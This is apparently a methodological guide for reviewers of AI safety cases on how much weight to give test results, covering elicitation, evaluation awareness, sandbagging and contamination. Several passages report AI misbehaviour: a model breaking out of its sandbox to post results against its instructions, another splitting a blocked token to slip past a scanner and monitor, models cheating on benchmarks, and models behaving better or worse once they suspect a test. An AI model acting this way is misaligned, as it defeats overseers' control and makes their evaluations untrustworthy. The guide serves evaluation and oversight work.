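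Kaur suggests a standard correction from survey statistics. If the prompts come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the tester divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. When the harm rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, the correction moves the likelihood ratio for a clean run from 0.07 to about 0.46, which makes the run weaker evidence for the lower rate. Kaur calls the correction a rough approximation, but correlation within groups clearly reduces the weight of a clean run.

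Developers rarely report enough for a reviewer to make this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. A reviewer would want the rate per response, because users receive individual responses.

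An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone has to start again without using anything learned from the first. Counting each prompt as a trial would greatly exaggerate the weight of a failure to elicit a capability.

Repeating a test doesn't help much if every attempt has the same weakness. In the test of ten attempts, a capable model had a 15% chance of success each time. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the scaffold lacks something essential, so that every attempt fails. The probability that a capable model fails all ten then rises from 20% to 44%, and the likelihood ratio of that result rises from 0.21 to 0.46. Even a hundred failed attempts could only lower the ratio to about 0.32, so testing with a different scaffold would provide far more evidence than another ninety attempts with the same one.

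### Setting the discount

The reviewer should first compare the testers' effort with that of the attacker or user named in the claim. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their subject knowledge, skill at elicitation and access to computing power. If a developer claims that its model can't help a novice, and the model failed when testers used a novice's prompts, the reviewer should discount that result only slightly. The reviewer should discount it more if novices could download an expert's scaffold. Testers need to make much more effort to support a claim about a well-funded criminal group.

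The comparison should cover the whole time the model will be in use, because computing gets cheaper and scaffolds improve. Attackers can also make up for a weaker model to some extent by running it for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute.

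Next, the reviewer should check whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues compare the scores at the full budget and at half of it, and express the difference in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A rise from 40% to 43% when the budget doubles equals about 10 points per tenfold increase. They treat anything below 1 point as nearly flat. By that standard, the scores of all ten models they examined on AISI's short hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. If an attacker could use more tokens than that, the reviewer should not treat the final score as the limit.

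An apparent plateau in benchmark scores can be misleading. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, recalls that researchers studying METR's machine learning tasks expected scores to level off as they gave models more samples. Scores seemed to level off slightly between 12 and 20 samples, but this levelling disappeared with more data. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found plateaus for models from every period it examined, so scores do not always keep rising. When there is no plateau, METR (2026) suggests reporting how quickly the score improves with spending.

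This check doesn't work for a model that never succeeds, because its score is flat at zero. No model completed AISI's 32-step network with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 10 or 20 million, a chart of complete takeovers would have shown a flat line for every model, including those that succeeded with larger budgets. A chart of steps completed would have been more informative, so the reviewer should ask for data on partial progress.

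AISI's data also suggest roughly how many tokens an agent needs: typically millions for a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions for a week's work. In MirrorCode, where models rebuild entire programs, Epoch AI allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. If a developer gave an agent 2 million tokens to attempt an attack that would take a skilled person 20 hours, a failure would deserve almost no weight, or the reviewer might exclude it.

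The reviewer can combine these judgements with the positive control result. Suppose the control passed 18 times out of 20, so that q₁ is about 90%, and q₀ is 5%. A failure would have a ratio of 0.11. Now suppose the score was still rising, and the reviewer thinks that one dangerous model in five would need more effort than the testers made, but no more than the expected attacker would make. That lowers q₁ to 72% and weakens the ratio to 0.29. A reviewer who started at 50% would then end at 23% instead of 10%.

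The "one in five" is a guess, and it more than doubles the final probability. The reviewer should write it down so that the developer can dispute it or, better, rerun the test with a larger budget. If the developer can't provide a positive control, the 90% is also a guess, and the reviewer should set it much lower.

The reviewer need not discount an adverse result because elicitation was weak. The reviewer might give the result less weight if it took more computing power than any likely attacker could afford, but should revisit that decision as computing costs fall.

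### Studies of older models

A developer might also cite academic research to show that AI systems are bad at some dangerous task. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives reviewers good reason to be careful with such studies. It identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of these, it could compare the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using Epoch AI's capability index.

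The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on that index, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most test dates. Fewer than a fifth of the papers with full text available gave one. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The researchers who stated dates may have been unusually careful, or the estimated dates may exaggerate the gap for the other papers.

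Weak elicitation is harder to measure because so few papers describe how they elicited the model's capabilities. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on, yet about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. A study in which GPT-4o mini fails at a task without tools or reasoning may be accurate, but it provides almost no evidence about a frontier model in late 2026. The reviewer should find out which model the researchers tested, and how, before giving such a paper any weight. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model and better elicitation.

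## Adjusting weight for differences between test and deployment

Thorough elicitation shows what a model can do in a test. In deployment, people may use the model in a different system, with other tools or safeguards, or for tasks the testers did not choose. They may leave it running for days when the test took an hour. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently as a result. These four differences can bias a result in either direction, so a reviewer who simply marks the result down for lack of realism will sometimes make the estimate less accurate.

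### A different system

Developers often test a model without the safeguards it will have in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests of models as agents, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models, but those tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. The result probably overstates the danger of the finished product. For an inability claim, though, it is still right to test the model without safeguards.

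Safeguards can also make behaviour slightly worse. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and when Fable's classifiers detect a risky request, they can hand the conversation to a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports a rerun of the company's behavioural audit with these safeguards switched on. In the audit, AI investigators put a model through simulated situations. The handover caused minor regressions on several measures because the replacement model was less well behaved. That model was also less able to help an attacker, so the handover may still have reduced the risk of serious harm.

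A reassuring test result usually overstates safety if the testers left out tools that the deployed system has. Drawing on their experience at Microsoft, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that a product can inherit a model's bad tendency but show it at a different rate than testers observed. Access controls may stop the tendency from doing harm, while new permissions create failures that no test of the model covered. In one of their examples, a security assistant accurately summarises the scans it ran but never scanned the most important machines. A test that graded only the summary would miss this.

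When a developer objects that evaluators tested the wrong system, repeating the test on the deployed system can settle the argument. Suppose an outside group tests a chatbot's answers about how to vote and reports many errors. The developer objects that the group used the programmer interface, where some of the chatbot's safeguards may have been inactive. The developer has identified a difference and the direction of its effect, but not the size. If the group then asks the same questions through the public website and finds a similar error rate, the difference probably matters little. A reviewer would want to see both error rates and how many questions each is based on.

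### Different tasks and users

Testers often choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so the failure rate on those prompts overstates how often ordinary users will see a failure. But testers can only write prompts for problems they have thought of, and they will miss others. In capability tests, simplified tasks tend to exaggerate what a model can do. If a model fails to take over a network that has no defenders, their absence makes the failure more reassuring.

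Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to remove the bias in the choice of prompts. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the new model's release, the same grader counted them in its real conversations.

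The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less frequent 84% of the time, counting only kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, predictions from the simulation were right 92% of the time, and predictions from the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a claim that a new model will misbehave less in ordinary use because it scored better on difficult prompts.

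For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as simply assuming that each rate would stay where it had been with the previous model. The simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, though among the 11 categories in which the rate changed substantially, it was closer in eight.

### Longer runs

Short tests can miss failures that appear only after hours of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught.

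In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's rules required entrants to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

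In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and had its program reassemble them later. A monitor that judged each action separately could have approved them all.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new adversarial tests based on the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention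 in the following weeks. The replays are fairly weak evidence for the monitor, because OpenAI gave no catch rate and the model may not have misbehaved the same way each time.

Short tests can miss failures that are likely in longer deployments. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, the chance of at least one violation is about 2% in a 20-step test and about 63% in a 1,000-step job. The risk in long runs may be even higher, because OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on. A clean record in one-hour tests therefore deserves very little weight for claims about week-long work. Tests based on past incidents help detect similar failures but may miss new kinds.

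### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to measure than a missing tool or a short time limit, and the result depends heavily on the method. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and decide which came from tests. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, but also wrongly gave that label to 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

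That experiment measured whether the model could recognise a test when asked. Unprompted mentions of being tested are much less common. In two groups of alignment tests, which look for bad behaviour rather than ability, statements that it was being tested appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure, the rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

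Comparisons of how well models detect tests need care. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, rankings can change depending on which model produced the ordinary conversations mixed in with the tests. A question that elicits the ability well in one model can also give results no better than chance in another.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers look at its internal activity. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied linear probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input) to Llama 3.3 70B in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. The probes distinguished test prompts from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.

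Anthropic combined the two approaches for Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that the model openly mentioned being tested in 1.1% of conversation turns. Its internal activity suggested unspoken awareness in another 6.5% of turns and was ambiguous in 9.4%. The model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, so a reviewer who saw only the 1.1% figure would badly underestimate how many transcripts the problem might affect.

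The share of audit transcripts in which evaluation awareness shaped a substantive choice appears to be rising. It was 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to the system card quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures can't be compared directly with the 29% for Mythos Preview, because they count only cases where internal readings linked the awareness to something the model did. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reviewer knows that the audit is less reliable but can't correct its scores.

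### How much awareness changes behaviour

The most direct way to estimate the effect is to change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes work with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's reasoning to remove or insert thoughts about being tested. A simpler method, described in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), is to add one line to the prompt saying that the environment is part of a benchmark. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues found individual neurons in QwQ-32B that were unusually active when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at their normal level of activity.

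| Source | Model | Change | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | o3 | Removed thoughts about testing | Covert actions | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Apollo Research | o3 | Inserted thoughts about testing | Covert actions | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| peralice | Fable 5.2 | Told it was in a benchmark | Cheating | 34% | 7% |
| peralice | Fable 5.1 | Told it was in a benchmark | Cheating | 57% | 53% |
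| Feng and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Held 30,000 neurons at normal level | Refusing harmful requests | 56.5% | 46.4% |

In every row, greater awareness of being tested goes with better behaviour, and the effect is large for o3 and Fable 5.2. Peralice's experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, an obvious trap. The change for Fable 5.1 may be small because its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, or because it had recognised the trap before anyone told it.

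Feng and colleagues' results are the most useful for a reviewer who wants to use such figures to decide how much to discount test results. Their row in the table covers only questions on which QwQ-32B never mentioned testing, with or without the change, so the fall in refusals can't have come from removing such mentions. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons at their normal level lowered refusals only to 54.5%.

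The researchers then divided the total fall in refusals, across all questions, into three parts. Removing the model's remarks about testing explained only 4–10% of it. About half came from a direct link between the neurons and refusal, unrelated to recognising a test. Unspoken awareness could account for at most the remaining 39–47%. So if a tester suppresses awareness in this way and refusals fall by ten points, roughly five of those points may be a side effect of the method. A reviewer who took the new score as the model's true behaviour would discount the original score too heavily. The breakdown comes from one fairly old model, and other methods may have larger or smaller side effects.

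The small role of the remarks fits with two other findings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on the models' behavior. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After the researchers suppressed every detectable mention of testing, the gap between test and deployment was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 points in another. Suppressing what a model writes about tests is therefore not enough to make it behave as it would in deployment.

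Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, raised or lowered this awareness by adjusting models' internal activity. Raising it in QwQ increased the share of harmful tasks the model carried out from 36% to 56%, perhaps because the model treated its actions as having no real consequences. In Qwen3, by contrast, lowering awareness increased the share from 20% to 42%.

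A model's behaviour in a test can depend a lot on what it thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. In one case from *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, the model considered both possibilities. It reasoned that the correct behaviour in a simulated test might be to refuse to pour a liquid, but decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

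An inability claim can be wrong if a capable model recognises the test and fails on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Anthropic looked for this in 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1's biological, chemical and hacking tests, and a grader model rated none above 1 out of 10 for signs of it. That is somewhat reassuring, but the check used only the transcripts, so it could have missed a model that held back without writing about it.

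### Setting the discount

The reviewer should start by listing how the test differs from real use, with the likely direction of each difference. For the fictional developer's good test, the list might look like this.

| Possible difference | Effect on a failed attack | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The product has tools that the test lacked | Looks too reassuring | Repeat the test with the product's tools |
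| The test network had no defenders | Looks less reassuring than it should | None needed |
| Customers will run the model for much longer | Looks too reassuring | Add a few very long runs |
| The model recognised the test | Looks too reassuring if it held back | Vary the clues, or suppress awareness |

The next step is to ask for a test that varies only the most important difference. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) did this for realism by giving an AI auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from. The scenarios' average score on a measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. This is a reason to discount this kind of audit less, though the improved scenarios were still fairly easy to tell from real use.

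More realistic details may not stop a model from recognizing a test if the task is odd. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. A scenario that asks an office assistant to choose between blackmail and being switched off may look like a test however convincing the emails are.

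Directly suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested requires access to its internals, which outside testers rarely have. Apollo Research argues that developers who use such methods should offer them to outside evaluators, and that evaluators without this access should assume awareness is always present and affects the results. One outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Palia and colleagues suggest that if nobody can run the extra test, the developer should explain why the difference between test and deployment should not matter, or narrow the claim to the conditions it tested. Otherwise, the reviewer should treat the claim as unsupported.

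The reviewer should compare earlier predictions with what happened in deployment. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, so a cautious reviewer might multiply each new forecast by five. But that would not have been enough for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated system and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

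This comparison works best for common, minor failures. A simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million. Nobody should wait for deployment data on a network takeover, although records of attempts that the monitors stopped would still help.

Evaluation awareness can spoil many tests at once. A missing tool affects only the tests that need it, but a model that holds back whenever it recognises a test could fail all of them, including tests by different teams with different scaffolds. Suppose a capable model fails each test 10% of the time by chance, and an incapable one fails 95% of the time. Four failures would then lower a reviewer's probability that the model is capable from 50% to about 1 in 8,000. If there is also a 10% chance that a capable model would recognise all four tests and fail on purpose, the probability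 falls only to 11%. More tests of the same kind would not lower it further, so one test that the model could not recognise, or a trustworthy check for sandbagging, would be more informative than any number of them.

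## Adjusting weight for contamination

A model that has seen a test before may recognise it and may also know the answers. This usually raises its score on a capability test. Contamination is therefore a small problem for the fictional developer, whose evidence consists of six failures, but a large one for a developer that reports a high score on a test of good behaviour.

### How a model comes to know a test

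The most familiar kind of contamination happens when developers train models on text from the web, which includes many benchmark questions and their solutions.

A model with internet access can also look up an answer during the test. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this solution contamination. They distinguish it from grader gaming, where the model exploits a fault in the scoring.

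Some tests ask a model to discover something people have already discovered. A model that has read about the discovery can pass without working it out, even if nobody leaked the test itself.

Finally, a developer may train a model against the measure, for example by rewarding good scores on a safety test or penalising words that a monitor looks for. The score can then improve while the behaviour stays the same or gets worse. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls this problem "Goodharting" and puts it under the same heading as contamination.

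### Which way a leak moves the result

In the earlier test of ten attempts, a capable model failed 20% of the time and an incapable one 95%. Suppose a leak gives any model that would otherwise have failed a 25% chance of passing. Both failure rates drop by a quarter, to 15% and 71%, so the likelihood ratio for a failure stays at 0.21. But the ratio for a success falls from 16 to about 3. A reviewer who initially thought the model was 50% likely to be capable would raise that to 75% after a success, instead of 94%.

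A reviewer therefore has no reason to discount a failure because of a leak that helps all models equally. The failure is stronger evidence of inability if the leak mainly helps capable models, as a partial walkthrough might. If the leak helps only incapable models, the failure is weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.28.

A leaked safety test is a bigger problem because the developer wants a high score and so has a reason to train on the test. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20%, so the ratio of the unsafe model's pass rate to the safe model's is 0.21. If the developer trains on the test's scenarios and an unsafe model then passes 90% of the time, the ratio rises to 0.95 and a pass is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

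Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a suite of tests that gave models an incentive to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. The model's responses had often included statements that it was being tested, and the suite consisted of many variants of only three scenarios.

Leaks usually raise capability scores, but they can also lower them. A model may recognise a published dangerous task and refuse it, or fail on purpose without saying so. A developer may also have trained the model on the published questions to make it refuse or forget them, and the model may then fail those questions but still answer similar ones. New questions can reveal both problems. If the model does clearly better on new dangerous questions than on equally hard published ones, its failure on the published ones is poor evidence that it lacks the capability.

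Safety tests that leak into training data can also make a model's behaviour worse. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had been trained on published transcripts from a study of deceptive AI and sometimes behaved like the AI in them.

### A benchmark that three companies' models had memorised

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a well-documented leak. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bugs in open-source software, and the original programmers' fixes are public. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

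OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. An AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and in the strongest cases a second AI judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away too much. All three models could reproduce fixes or exact details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited one fix when given only the task's ID.

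OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions that differed from the original programmer's. Benchmark scores could therefore be too low for a skilled model that had never seen the fixes and too high for one that had memorized them.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark but did not estimate how many points contamination had added. The audit is good evidence that reviewers should distrust the scores, but they can't use it to work out how much to subtract.

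### Other ways to detect a leak

Searching the training data for a test's text finds exact copies, but *LastingBench* (2025) notes that such searches often miss paraphrases. Benchmark designers can also mark their files with a unique random string of characters. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string, and a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on such a document. If the model can't complete it, the questions may still have leaked, because people often copy questions without the marker.

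Statistical detectors look for subtler signs that a model has trained on a benchmark. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three detectors on models whose training data was mostly known. The detectors were right in only 201 of 335 checks. The table covers the first 32 checks, half of which used data the models had trained on.

| Detector | How it works | Training data correctly flagged | Unseen data wrongly flagged |
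|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect text with similar text the model has not seen | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Makes the same comparison with artificial text | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| CoDeC | Checks whether seeing examples from the dataset makes the model less confident | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

CoDeC flagged everything in these checks, so its warnings had no weight. LLM Dataset Inference did well because it had unseen text that closely matched the suspect text. When the two differ in style or subject, the method can report a leak where there is none. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that developers' records of their training data are still the most reliable evidence.

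A date split compares a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training cutoff. A large drop suggests memorisation, unless the later tasks are harder.

Evaluators can avoid some of that doubt by writing new questions to match the old ones. To check the match, they can give both sets to a model trained before the benchmark came out. If that model scores six points lower on the new questions, six points of any other model's drop are probably due to the new questions being harder.

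Comparing scores on old and new questions requires many of both. With 100 of each and scores near 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 14 points in either direction, at 95% confidence. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 770 of each.

Transcript searches can find answers that a model looked up during the test. The 0.3% cheating rate mentioned earlier came from CAISI's search of logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench, which found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. CAISI also found 0.1% solution contamination on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures are lower bounds. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating and recommends using AI tools to search more logs.

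The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates on AISI's hacking tests that range from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. The rates also include guessing and attacks on the test's infrastructure, so they can't be compared directly with CAISI's.

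None of these methods can show that a benchmark will stay clean. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a later web crawl may pick up a benchmark that is clean today. It recommends recording the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI had to deal with this problem when it tested whether models could carry out AI research on their own. It asked models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

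Epoch AI credited Sol with 15% of SDPO's improvement over an existing method, after adjusting for slower training and excluding gains from rerunning near-identical experiments until one scored well by chance. A more generous assessment gave Sol 35%. Owen's full report puts Fable 5 at 2%, which the summary treats as no improvement.

Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably trained on the SDPO paper. Both did better than the first two models, but neither fully solved the task. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memorisation. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results.

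Astra's score is very weak evidence that models became better at invention within a few months, although a reviewer who compared only the scores might conclude that they had. Astra's failure to match SDPO is more informative, because it suggests that the model had trouble carrying out a research idea it already knew.

Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still fell short of SDPO's results. Deliberately leaking the answer to the same model is a good way to measure how much a leak helps, since comparing old and new models mixes the effect of the leak with other improvements. But this test covered one task and a few models, so it can't establish how much prior knowledge would help with other research.

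### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Training against a measure can damage evidence that would otherwise be very useful. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers read it for signs of cheating or bad intentions. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning.

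Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) records a 61% fall in open discussion of shortcuts, which would have made the model seem more honest to anyone who read only its reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.

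Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model took a shortcut, then finds no mention of one in its reasoning. If models that take no shortcut never mention one, the likelihood ratio for finding no mention was 0.11 at the start of the run and 0.36 at the end. The reviewer's probability would therefore fall to 10% at the start but only to 27% at the end. An open admission of cheating would still be strong adverse evidence at both points.

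The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run without it the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. But the affected run was small and not part of a production model, so reviewers shouldn't assume that 0.36 holds for other models.

Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that this can hide deliberate misbehaviour. If a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, the new model may partly inherit the problem. Developers should therefore disclose such accidents in a model's predecessors too. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the model's reasoning, which limits the damage to that report's argument.

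### Setting the discount

When a model fails a dangerous task, the reviewer should look for signs that it refused, held back or had been trained to forget the questions. Without such signs, a leak of the questions is no reason to give the failure less weight. The fictional developer could add a few new puzzles to its tests as a check.

For a success or a good safety score, the developer should rescore the test without the suspect answers. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview on SWE-bench. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the model's system card, an AI auditor compared each solution with the original and estimated the probability that it was memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. *Section 6*, another summary of the card, reports that the model still showed gains at every probability cut-off Anthropic tried. If a gain disappears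 at the stricter cut-offs, the reviewer should give it little weight.

Rerunning suspect questions with the leak blocked is better than marking them all wrong. Anthropic found 11 suspect answers when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. It blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

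If nobody can rerun the questions, the reviewer can calculate the score twice, counting all the suspect answers first as right and then as wrong. Suppose a model solves 30 of 40 hacking puzzles and eight solutions are suspect. Its score without the leak is probably between 22 and 30. If the developer's threshold for concern is 20, the leak makes no difference to the decision. If the threshold is 25, the reviewer needs better evidence.

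The reviewer should ask for a new private test when the leak could change the decision and the developer can't separate the leak's effect on the score from the model's ability. Anthropic left the image-understanding benchmark MMMU-Pro out of its Mythos Preview results because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination. In a safety case, if the developer leaves out a test that supports a necessary claim, another test has to support that claim. The reviewer should also ask for a new test if the developer trained the model on a safety test's scenarios, because removing a few suspect answers can't correct that score.

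People who don't work for the developer should write the new test after the model's training ends, and keep the questions and scoring method private. They should run it without internet access, or with the relevant pages blocked if the task requires searching. OpenAI calls privately written tests resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. If the disputed result is that the model succeeded at a dangerous task, the developer should pay for the new test and treat the model as capable of that task until the results are in.

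## Combining the admitted results into a judgement

The reviewer of the fictional safety case can now estimate the probability that the model can take over a company's network without a person steering it. The reviewer starts with the prior odds that it can and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each admitted result, without counting the same evidence twice. The figures below are made up.

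### The developer's six failures

Before looking at any results, the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is capable. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be capable and 800 would not. After adjusting for elicitation, test-deployment mismatch and contamination, the reviewer estimates that a capable model would fail the developer's well-run test 20% of the time and an incapable one 95% of the time. So 40 capable models and 760 incapable ones would fail it. Capable models make up 40 of the 800 failures, or 5%.

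A two-step reviewer excludes the five puzzle tests because the developer still hasn't explained how the new version differs from the one it tested, so the reviewer's estimate stays at 5.0%. A one-step reviewer has to weigh them. With a basic scaffold and a small budget, a capable model might fail each test 80% of the time and an incapable model 98% of the time, so each failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.82.

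Multiplying in that ratio five times lowers the probability to 1.9%. This calculation assumes that the tests were independent, meaning that for a model of known ability, the result of one test doesn't help predict the others. But these tests shared a scaffold, a budget and a type of puzzle. If the scaffold kept a capable model from solving one set, it probably did the same in the other four. At the extreme, the five tests repeat a single observation, so the ratio counts once and the probability falls only to 4.1%.

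The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the shared set-up makes a capable model fail every test, and otherwise the model fails each test half the time. It still fails any one test 80% of the time, but it fails all five 61% of the time, compared with 33% if the tests were independent. The reviewer's final probability is then 3.4%.

Excluding the puzzle tests prevents the double counting but ignores a little real evidence. A one-step reviewer who notices the dependence and handles it correctly also avoids the double counting and still uses that evidence, but this is harder than the two-step reviewer's task of noticing a version number.

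The two-step reviewer was also lucky, because the version rule has nothing to do with dependence. If the developer had run the same five tests on the new version, all five might have been admissible, and the reviewer would have had to deal with the dependence.

### The researcher's result

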